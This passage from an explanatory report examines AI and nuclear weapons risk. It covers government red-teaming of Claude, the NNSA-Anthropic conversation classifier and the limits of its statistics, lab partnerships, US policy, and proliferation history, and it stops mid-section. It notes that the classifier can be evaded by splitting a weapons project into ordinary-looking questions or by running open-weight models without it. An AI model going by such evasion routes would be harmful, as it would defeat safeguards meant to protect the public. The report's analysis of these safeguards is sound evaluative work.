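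These limits help explain why public tests of weapons knowledge may leave out nuclear topics. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, one of the question sets Google DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, omits them despite its name. Authors who wanted a nuclear section would need the Department of Energy to review any question that might contain Restricted Data. The questions that passed would probably be close to textbook material, and the rejected ones would give the authors hints about what was secret. The result would hardly be worth the effort for an academic team.

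### Should a separate category mean less testing?

Secrecy is a fair reason to treat nuclear risk separately, as OpenAI did in 2025, because a rating that combines it with other risks can hide a lack of nuclear evidence. A company that tries hard to draw nuclear secrets out of its own model also takes some risk. If it succeeds, its staff will have created material they may be unable to recognise as secret and are not equipped to protect.

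But this argument applies only to companies working alone. Government weapons scientists know the right answers, can grade a model's work and have secure places to keep it, so the secrecy that prevents a company from running a full test is a reason for the government to run one. In its October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, the White House told the Department of Energy to develop rapid, systematic tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, "including using restricted data".

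Government testing has its own weaknesses. Outsiders cannot check a classified result, and company leaders without clearances may have to decide on a release based only on a summary. The government also buys AI models, including for national security work, so it has an interest in their release as well as their safety. Its testers may be slow or short of staff, which could delay a harmless model if the company must wait for them. If testing is voluntary, the company can release the model before the tests are finished.

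On balance, secrecy is a much better reason to put nuclear risk in a separate category than to require no test. A framework could leave nuclear risk out of the company's own ratings and still make release depend on a government evaluation, if the government had agreed to do one. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy does this. Such a commitment would cover only companies that have a relationship with the government. Zhang and Henderson warn that private conversations may work for a handful of large developers but not for the smaller ones that will follow. The smaller developers that publish their weights need a test most, because a result that arrives after release is too late.

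## What have companies and US nuclear laboratories done together?

US government nuclear specialists have tested Anthropic's models since April 2024, and in 2025 they helped the company build a tool to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. OpenAI has also worked with the government's weapons laboratories, mostly by supplying models for their scientists to use. A laboratory that uses a model to study ageing plutonium mainly learns whether the model is a good research assistant, and not necessarily whether it would help a stranger build a bomb. Press releases tend to describe both kinds of work as national security partnerships.

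The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, is the main government body involved. It oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, whose staff have the classified knowledge that companies lack.

### Red-teaming in a top secret environment

Axios made the testing public in November 2024 in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April, looking for ways to misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. It then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and believed this was the first time a frontier model had run in a top secret environment.

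In that environment, testers with clearances could ask about classified steps and grade the answers, though Anthropic's staff could not see everything the testers saw. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, described the aim as testing for outputs that could represent "nuclear or radiological risks", so the stated aim covered more than nuclear explosives.

The red-teaming continued after the pilot. The NNSA also tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 before their release in May 2025, and Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the evaluations were ongoing.

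Outsiders therefore know which early models the NNSA tested, roughly when, and in what kind of environment. They do not know what the testers asked, how they graded the answers, whether any answer contained Restricted Data, or whether the NNSA ever advised Anthropic to change or delay a model. In 2024 the company declined to disclose the pilot's findings because they were sensitive, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the results were reassuring or whether they were alarming and Anthropic quietly fixed the problem.

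### Building the nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started on safeguards. The result, announced in August 2025, was a classifier for nuclear conversations. Anthropic describes how the two sides built it:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, drawing on what its red-teamers had learned. The indicators separate possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA kept the list at a level of classification that allowed it to give Anthropic a copy.
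2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.
3. The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate several hundred artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the labels the prompts should have received.
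5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.
6. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a percentage of Claude's real traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

Anthropic did not want to give users' conversations to a national security agency, and the NNSA could not share secrets. Using artificial prompts avoided both problems. The method also avoids much of the difficulty of grading tests of models' nuclear knowledge, because the NNSA only had to say whether a conversation looked worrying, which reveals much less than saying whether a technical claim is true.

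The classifier is therefore a safeguard rather than a test of what Claude can do. It can flag a user who asks for help with a weapon, whether Claude's answer would have been useful, wrong or a refusal.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were right. In real conversations, however, it flagged some that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected those mistakes with a step it calls hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together to give it more context.

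Anthropic's main evidence that the classifier catches real attempts is that it flagged deliberately dangerous prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a fair test of whether the classifier works outside the laboratory, but red-teamers writing openly alarming prompts are probably easier to catch than an engineer who splits a project into ordinary-looking questions.

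### What a test of 300 prompts can support

Anthropic published these results as percentages without the counts behind them, but the percentages are enough to estimate the counts. The classifier flagged no harmless prompts, so every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. The misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) must have been concerning. The set of 300 therefore had about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

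A clean run on 80 harmless prompts does not show that the false-alarm rate is zero. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still get through 80 of them without a mistake about 45% of the time, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times is about 0.45. The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the false-alarm rate, p, at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

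(1 − p)^80 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.037

The test result is therefore consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to about 3.7%. At the upper limit, the classifier would raise about 37,000 false alarms for every million harmless nuclear conversations, though the true number may be far lower. To bring the upper limit down to 1,000 per million, Anthropic would have needed to test about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

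The false-alarm rate matters so much because genuine attempts are rare. If there were 100 concerning conversations for every million harmless nuclear ones (an invented figure), the classifier would catch about 95 of them. With the false-alarm rate at its 3.7% ceiling, it would also flag 37,000 harmless conversations, so about one flag in 390 would be genuine. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about one in 12 would be. Anthropic wrote that its result suggests the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". Eighty prompts are too few to support a claim that strong, and the flagged conversations about the Middle East show that harmless discussions do set it off. The additional review of flagged conversations probably screens out many of the false alarms.

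The detection rate is more certain because it rests on more prompts. By the same sort of calculation, 94.8% of about 220 is compatible with a true rate between roughly 91% and 97%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* highlighted the 5.2% the classifier missed, after first misreporting them as harmless conversations wrongly flagged. A miss matters more if the classifier is used to block answers, since letting even one dangerous question through is a failure. Monitoring accounts gives it more chances, because a person working on a weapon would need many conversations. Anthropic has described its nuclear classifier as monitoring only part of the traffic. If it covered a tenth of conversations, for instance, it would catch about 9.5% of the concerning ones.

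All of these figures apply to real conversations only if those conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that they do not, describing actual traffic as "more complex and surprising". It also does not say whether the published scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier, and reusing prompts would inflate the scores.

### Critics of the classifier

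In an October 2025 WIRED report, Heidy Khlaaf questioned what the NNSA's red-teaming could have shown. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry. She argued that if Claude had never learned sensitive nuclear material in training, a failure to draw dangerous answers out of it would reveal little about how thorough the testers' questions were. In her view, a classifier that combines that inconclusive result with common nuclear knowledge falls well short of what nuclear safeguarding normally means. She also objected to lightly regulated private companies having access to very sensitive government data.

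Anthropic replied that much of its safety work, including the classifier, consists of building systems in advance to catch risks that may come later. It added that working with the NNSA lets it assess the risks properly and design safeguards against misuse.

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, whom WIRED also interviewed, did not find current models very worrying in most cases. He still thought the concern was serious because nobody knows what models will be able to do in a few years, and he wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which danger it had in mind.

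Khlaaf is right that a test cannot find knowledge a model lacks, and that finding nothing is weak evidence about the questions. But her criticism depends on the NNSA having found little, and nobody outside the programme knows whether it did. The classifier also depends less on the red-teaming result than she suggests, because it is meant to recognise what a person is trying to do. The NNSA's specialists know from their ordinary work which subjects would interest a weapon maker, whatever Claude said in the tests.

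Anthropic's reply, however, does not address whether the indicators are complete. The NNSA had to leave out anything it could not share, so the classifier may be most likely to miss questions that come close to secrets. Only the NNSA could check for such gaps, by testing the classifier with classified questions in a secure environment, and Anthropic's account does not mention such a test.

Khlaaf's wider views help explain her scepticism. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which she co-wrote some months before the classifier came out, argues that AI companies have replaced the strict risk thresholds of nuclear and defence engineering with vaguer ideas of safety, and that this has helped lower the standard for military uses of AI.

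### Have other companies adopted it?

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. More than a year later, no other developer appears to have announced that it uses the classifier or a version built with the NNSA.

That doesn't prove that nobody does, because companies often keep quiet about their misuse detection. But "easily" was optimistic, since a classifier built for one company's systems needs fresh testing on another's traffic, and a developer that wanted to improve on the original list would need its own relationship with the NNSA. Anthropic itself said that others could build similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". Developers that publish their models' weights would gain little, because anyone running a downloaded copy can leave the classifier out.

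### OpenAI and the weapons laboratories

OpenAI signed its main agreement with the national laboratories in January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes a plan with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the three NNSA laboratories share. It lists uses including basic science, medicine, energy and protecting the power grid. It also mentions the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, for which OpenAI promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

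According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 model by the end of August. The laboratory's planned uses for the machine included studying how plutonium ages and making sure that protections against biological threats work. The plutonium research concerns the upkeep of existing weapons, whose material changes slowly as it decays.

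OpenAI and Los Alamos have also tested models for danger, but the published tests are in biology. Before the 2025 agreement, they had worked together in the laboratory on the risk that advanced models could help create biological weapons. OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that it expected the new agreement to lead to safety work across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Eleven months later, OpenAI's review of the partnership, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), mentioned the models on Venado, the bioscience evaluations, and an event at which more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried AI models on their own research problems. It does not mention testing for nuclear risk. Such tests may exist and be secret, but Anthropic disclosed that it had run its own without revealing the results.

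In explaining its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that nobody could study nuclear risk fully without classified information. This was awkward because the company already had an agreement with all three weapons laboratories and some researchers with clearances. However, its cleared staff advised on how scientists used the model, which may not have given them access to nuclear secrets, and Venado seems to have been running o3 only some months after the framework came out. Still, by late 2025 one of OpenAI's strongest models was on a classified machine, surrounded by people who could have graded its answers, which is most of what a proper nuclear test needs.

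Ordinary use on that machine is a poor substitute for a test. Scientists ask for help with legitimate work and notice when the model is useful, whereas a red-teamer plays a government or group with particular gaps and records which ones the model fills. OpenAI has not published how a worrying answer found by a laboratory scientist would reach the people who decide on releases.

Anthropic also supplies the laboratories with research tools. In *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*, Anthropic announced access to Claude for about 10,000 staff in fields that include nuclear deterrence. This was separate from the NNSA's red-teaming, and the announcement is not evidence about Claude's dangers.

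Closer ties could also change what future models know. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the laboratories' archives and simulations are attractive as training data because companies are running short of good text from the internet. The author recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories, and warns that data might be easier to steal from a company or a cloud service. If nuclear data did get into a commercial model, Khlaaf's point about what Claude had never learned would no longer be reassuring.

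### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's programme for speeding up science with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced agreements under it in December 2025, on the day of a White House launch event. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding, which sets up ways to share information and leaves projects to later agreements. Fusion energy was its main example. Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership on energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity, and mentioned the nuclear classifier only as a past project. Neither announcement contains a commitment to test models for nuclear risk. Microsoft describes a similar role for itself, offering cloud services approved for data up to the Secret level and help with nuclear research and permits.

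The projects since then have also been about science and engineering. Los Alamos and Sandia are to lead 13 of them, in areas such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*). In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that it had designed with AI and supercomputers and built partly by 3D printing. NNSA said these methods had sharply reduced the time from design to test flight (NNSA, 2026).

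| Cooperation | Purpose | Test of nuclear danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the NNSA, red-teaming from April 2024 | Find out whether Claude could help someone misuse nuclear knowledge | Yes, with results unpublished |
| Anthropic and the NNSA, classifier of August 2025 | Spot concerning conversations on Claude | No, it sorts users' conversations |
| Anthropic and Livermore, 2025 | Research assistant for staff | No |
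| OpenAI and Los Alamos, biology evaluations | Measure help with biological threats and laboratory work | No, biology only |
| OpenAI and the three NNSA laboratories, Venado, 2025 | Research on a classified machine | None announced |
| Genesis Mission agreements, December 2025 | Science, energy and productivity | None announced |

The NNSA's own use of AI is indirect evidence about the danger. The Department of Energy writes on its web page *AI* that the NNSA is exploring AI for every stage of a nuclear weapon's life, and that AI might drastically cut the time needed to field a new one. The agency therefore expects AI to help a state that already has experts and fissile material, the situation that Anthropic's former threshold for state programmes described. However, the NNSA can combine AI with secret data and some of the world's fastest computers, so its gains do not show how much a public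 chatbot would help another government.

### What presidents have told the Department of Energy to do

The department's testing role began with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required it to develop tools and test environments for judging whether AI systems could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical or energy-security threats. Biden added the tests with classified data in a memorandum of October 2024.

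President Trump repealed the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the repeal seems to have had little effect on the NNSA's work with Anthropic. The red-teaming continued, and the classifier came out seven months after the repeal. On the same web page, the department says that it leads "the safety testing and systematic evaluations" of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk on the government's behalf, through the NNSA, and coordinates assessments of chemical, biological and other threats.

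Other agencies take part through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set it up in November 2024. Its members included the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and ten national laboratories. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, so the taskforce gave it a way to bring nuclear specialists into that work. The taskforce has published little about nuclear risk, and it is unclear how often the specialists took part.

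In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the government early access to some models because of cyberattack risk rather than nuclear risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyberattack ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the analysis, objects that one official both sets and applies the standard, and wants independent research centres to assess it.

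A model's nuclear ability does not determine whether this order covers it. The models that are best at hacking are likely to be the best at physics and engineering too, so the government may well get early access to the ones that matter for nuclear risk. But the order, as Liu describes it, does not direct the NNSA to use that early access. Thirty days would also be tight, since the NNSA's pilot with Anthropic took about ten months to cover two models.

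### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's cooperation with the NNSA ran into trouble in February 2026 because of an unrelated dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on access for every lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The following week the Pentagon formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a step that Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) called unprecedented and that could force other government contractors to stop using Claude.

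*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* account in which the two sides quarreled partly over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

The effect on laboratory use was fairly direct. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that staff across Lawrence Livermore had access to Claude, and that Lawrence Berkeley, another Department of Energy laboratory, had access too. The government's purchasing agency ended the agreement that made Claude available to all three branches of government. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

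It is harder to tell what happened to the red-teaming. Testing a model for danger is arguably not the kind of use the president meant, but the testers need Claude to run on a system the government can access, and the spokesperson made no exception for safety work. In its February risk report, published the same week as the president's order, Anthropic said it was working closely with the Department of Energy on nuclear risk. The classifier can keep running because Anthropic operates it, but if the NNSA stopped contributing, nobody with access to classified information would be updating its indicators as models and users change.

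Some agencies kept their ties longer than others. Parts of the NSA, which is separate from the NNSA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model until June, when *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that they had lost it.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

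Shortly after the president's order, OpenAI announced that it would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic, which has the longest public record of testing its models for nuclear risk, thus fell out with the government just as OpenAI, its main competitor, moved closer to it. OpenAI has published no nuclear test results since early 2025. This kind of dispute makes it hard in practice for a framework to make a release depend on a government nuclear evaluation. If Anthropic had promised in 2025 to wait for the NNSA's verdict on every new model, it would have spent the spring of 2026 waiting on a department that was reviewing whether it could use Claude.

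## How much could AI help someone build a nuclear weapon?

The NNSA's tests of Claude may have answered part of this question, but the results are secret. The public debate draws on the history of weapons programmes, surveys of specialists and a few tests that companies have published. Most specialists surveyed think a government with some nuclear industry would gain more from AI than a terrorist group would, because a terrorist group mainly lacks fissile material, which a model cannot supply. They disagree more about how much a government would gain and whether AI would make secret programmes harder to find.

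### Material and industry

Sceptics of AI's role emphasise the difficulty of getting nuclear material. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) describe access to this material as the main bottleneck for anyone other than a state. They think a modern weapon is probably beyond a non-state group, though such a group might manage a crude device with information that is already public. This supports the sceptical view. If the information is already public, a chatbot that repeats it removes no barrier, and guarding the material matters far more.

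The Frontier Model Forum drew a similar conclusion from workshops it held with the VCDNP in 2025, suggesting that strengthening the security of nuclear facilities might do more good than concentrating on what AI models can do. The Forum's members are AI companies, which would benefit from that conclusion, though this doesn't make it wrong. A bigger limitation is that the organisers left out weapon design because of its secrecy and concentrated on theft and sabotage, so the workshops cannot show that AI would add little to weapon design.

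A government can make its own nuclear material, but Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025) found that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme. They also ask why a weapon maker would need AI. Scientists worked out the basic physics eighty years ago, and designers then refined it over decades of computing and testing. Established nuclear powers have little left to gain on design, and a newcomer may prefer a proven method to a model's untested suggestion.

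### The Nth Country Experiment

The best evidence about how far public knowledge can take a newcomer comes from a 1960s project at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. In spring 1964, the laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a "credible" nuclear weapon without using secret information. France had become the fourth country with the bomb in 1960, and analysts had begun to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number that might follow. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed the project from heavily censored records.

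The physicists could use published literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They had to avoid all contact with classified information, and the committee supervising them communicated only in writing, because a facial expression might have told them they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be classified from the moment it was created.

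Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Dobson and Selden finished a draft report in December 1966 and staged a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, by which time the project had used about three person-years. They learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at the laboratory. According to Dobson, James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, then told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

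This was a test of design alone, and nobody built the device. The government still withholds the report's main conclusions, so outsiders have to rely on the verdict of the laboratory's own experts. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country already had factories and workshops. The design took three people, while making the plutonium would have taken several hundred. The plutonium was also by far the largest expense, at an estimated $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, including salaries.

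Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But they may have taken longer than necessary. They chose the harder of two basic types of weapon partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results.

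This result supports arguments on both sides of the AI debate. If three newcomers with a good library could produce a workable design, an AI model could save at most part of three person-years in a programme that employs hundreds. But the three were unusually able, and a strong model might give a country without physicists of that quality the expertise that the experiment took for granted.

### Skill that does not pass through text

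Designing a nuclear weapon takes less work than building one that functions, and much of the difference is tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied this know-how in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the historical record and designers' own recollections. Some of it may be impossible to put into words, according to their definition, which is quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. They argued that if all designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense become uninvented. Making them again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

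In an article about their research in The Independent, the two recalled that physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project had at first expected the fissile material to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

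Later programmes had written knowledge to draw on from the start and still struggled. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes several examples. The Soviet Union had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos, but still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb blueprint and fissile material from China in 1982, which did little to speed up its programme. Livermore opened in 1952 with full access to what Los Alamos had written down, but its first two test devices failed. Dennis writes that American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that they had only about 50 fully experienced designers at the height of the Cold War.

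These cases show that blueprints alone are not enough, but they do not show how much of each delay came from missing skill. The Soviet Union had to build a whole nuclear industry, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore's designers deliberately tried new materials and techniques. The account of Pakistan relies on news reports, as Dennis acknowledges. Dennis claims only that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" that makes a programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

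There are two reasons to think a language model could help with tacit knowledge, even though it learns mostly from what people have written. The first, which Dennis points out, is that tacit knowledge changes over time. When biologists invented the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy. Automated manufacturing could do the same for some of the skills that weapon makers need.

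The other reason is that reasoning can often solve practical problems. If a worker's part keeps cracking, an experienced colleague, or possibly a model, may be able to work out why from a description. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can suggest fixes for such problems and may reduce, but not remove, the need for human expertise. But they doubt that a novice could use the advice. Many of their experts remarked that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

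### What help with one step does to the whole project

Bajema and Zarka stress that a weapon maker has to succeed at every stage, and a little arithmetic shows what follows from this. Suppose a project has four steps, and a failure at any one of them ends it. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the four separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

All the figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the sums behave.

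| Step | Small group | Government with a civilian nuclear industry |
|---|---|---|
| Get fissile material | 1% | 50% |
| Produce a workable design | 80% | 80% |
| Build a weapon that works | 25% | 50% |
| Escape detection until the end | 50% | 25% |
| Complete all four | 0.1% | 5% |

If an AI model gave the small group a perfect design, the chance of success at that step would rise from 80% to 100%, and the chance of finishing would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 800. Design was already the easiest step, so even perfect help multiplies the chance of finishing by only 1.25. In general, perfect help with a step multiplies that chance by 1/p, where p is the chance of succeeding at the step unaided.

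If the model helps with the hardest step, for example by helping the group plan a theft, and raises the chance of getting material from 1% to 5%, the overall chance of success rises fivefold, to one in 200. This help is far from perfect, but it has a much greater effect than a flawless design.

In the same calculation, if the model made every step except getting the material certain to succeed, the group would still finish only 1% of the time, because the whole project can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. This is the bottleneck argument. However, 1% is ten times the original 0.1%, and a tenfold rise in a small chance of losing a city would matter a great deal. The sceptical conclusion therefore also depends on AI giving little help with building and hiding.

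No single step is nearly impossible for the government, so modest help makes more difference. If AI raises its chances with material and construction from 50% to 60% each, and its chance of staying hidden from 25% to 35%, its overall chance of success roughly doubles, from 5% to 10%. That increase is about fifty times the small group's overall chance of success.

A government whose first method fails can try another, so AI may save years rather than improve the chance of success at each step. A model that only speeds up the engineering would also make the programme harder to detect. If foreign intelligence has a 10% chance of discovering a programme in any one year, a ten-year programme has a 35% chance of staying hidden (0.9^10), and a seven-year programme has a 48% chance.

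### Why governments may gain more than terrorists

Bajema and Zarka's study is the main published evidence for this view. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded the year-long study. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, ran a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and held a workshop on likely trends. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. Most were from the United States and allied countries, and the researchers deliberately favoured specialists who advise governments.

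The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". Most thought that specialised machine-learning tools could help with weapon design if they had good data, but that general chatbots would help only modestly. They expected small gains from AI-assisted 3D printing and robotics, and doubted that either would help much with the most specialised parts. The gains would go mainly to programmes that already have money and expertise. However, AI may help a new programme in a country with some industry but few specialists more than it helps established nuclear powers, which have already optimised their designs.

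Anthropic's threshold for state programmes covered this kind of programme until February 2026. It is also the hardest kind for companies to observe, because a government with a secret programme has good reason to avoid an American company's chatbot, where a classifier might flag its questions. The government would more likely run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

Specialists disagree about how much a lack of data limits the help AI could give. Bajema and Zarka argue that an AI tool is only as good as its training data, and that data on nuclear weapons is mostly secret or missing. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, reply in effect that this matters less for general-purpose models. Companies pay for models that are good at mathematics, coding and science, and a weapon maker can use the same abilities, even though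 nobody would pay to develop a model for bomb makers. Their argument is stronger for calculation than for the classified steps, where a capable model may reason well but start from wrong assumptions.

The other obstacle is organisation. Bajema and Zarka note that nuclear engineers and AI specialists rarely work in the same teams, and that bureaucracy slows ambitious projects. Allison and Herzog discuss a similar argument by the scholar Montgomery that states may struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they have with complicated hardware in the past. Allison and Herzog answer that commercial AI is now so common that most states will already have people who can use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the army's drone operations. Their answer seems right about chatbots, which need little training to use, but less so about custom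 models trained on a programme's own data.

### Hiding a programme

Allison and Herzog worry more that AI could help a government hide a weapons program than that it could help design a weapon. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have mostly looked for the production of fissile material, because assembling a weapon leaves far fewer signs. If AI and advanced manufacturing let a government use fewer people, smaller sites and less foreign equipment, inspectors will have less to find.

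They turn this into a simple model. P(t) stands for a weapon maker's ability to hide at time t, and D(t) for the world's ability to detect. Their Relative Advantage Index is the difference:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

They start with P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30 and detection is well ahead. P grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as the technology matures. D grows in jumps, because governments tend to improve detection after a shock. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, for example, led to wider inspection powers. Suppose P doubles to 40 while a new satellite system raises D to 55. The index is then −15, and detection still leads. If P doubles again before detection next improves, the index reaches +25 and a secret programme becomes the better option.

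This only shows what would follow if concealment improved faster than detection. Allison and Herzog chose starting values that reflect a general view that detection is ahead. Their index has no units, and they describe it as a heuristic, not a prediction. They run several scenarios, including one in which AI's contribution levels off. AI also helps inspectors search satellite images and spot suspicious trade, although their agencies adopt new tools slowly.

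The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear danger, heard a related concern when it interviewed 32 experts on AI and other new technologies. Several were seriously worried that AI combined with advanced manufacturing could make it easier to enrich uranium in secret. Enrichment technology has already become cheaper and harder to spot. If they are right, AI would help with the step whose difficulty sceptics rely on. But the interviewees also emphasised how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons programme, and NTI reports their judgement without testing whether a model could do what they feared.

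Procurement raises a similar problem. A government that cannot make some piece of equipment has to buy it abroad without alerting export-control officials. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought AI could help find weak points in supply chains and buy things covertly. This help involves fairly ordinary searching, writing and impersonation, which chatbots do well. A test of nuclear knowledge would miss it, and so would a classifier that looks only for questions about weapons.

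None of this shows whether a government wants a weapon. Bajema and Zarka criticise much of the writing on AI and weapons for ignoring intent, and note that few actors with the means to make terrible weapons have chosen to. Allison and Herzog agree that a country needs both the will and the opportunity to build a bomb, but add that the two interact, because a government that once thought it too difficult may reconsider when it becomes easier.

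In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (April 2026), Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini warn that AI could enable states and other groups to develop more sophisticated weapons. The report followed five workshops with experts on AI safety and on deterring these weapons, held by RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. It lists research priorities but does not estimate how much AI would help someone build a weapon.

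### The physics and software results of 2026

Most of these studies date from 2025 and describe weaker models. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained mistakes.

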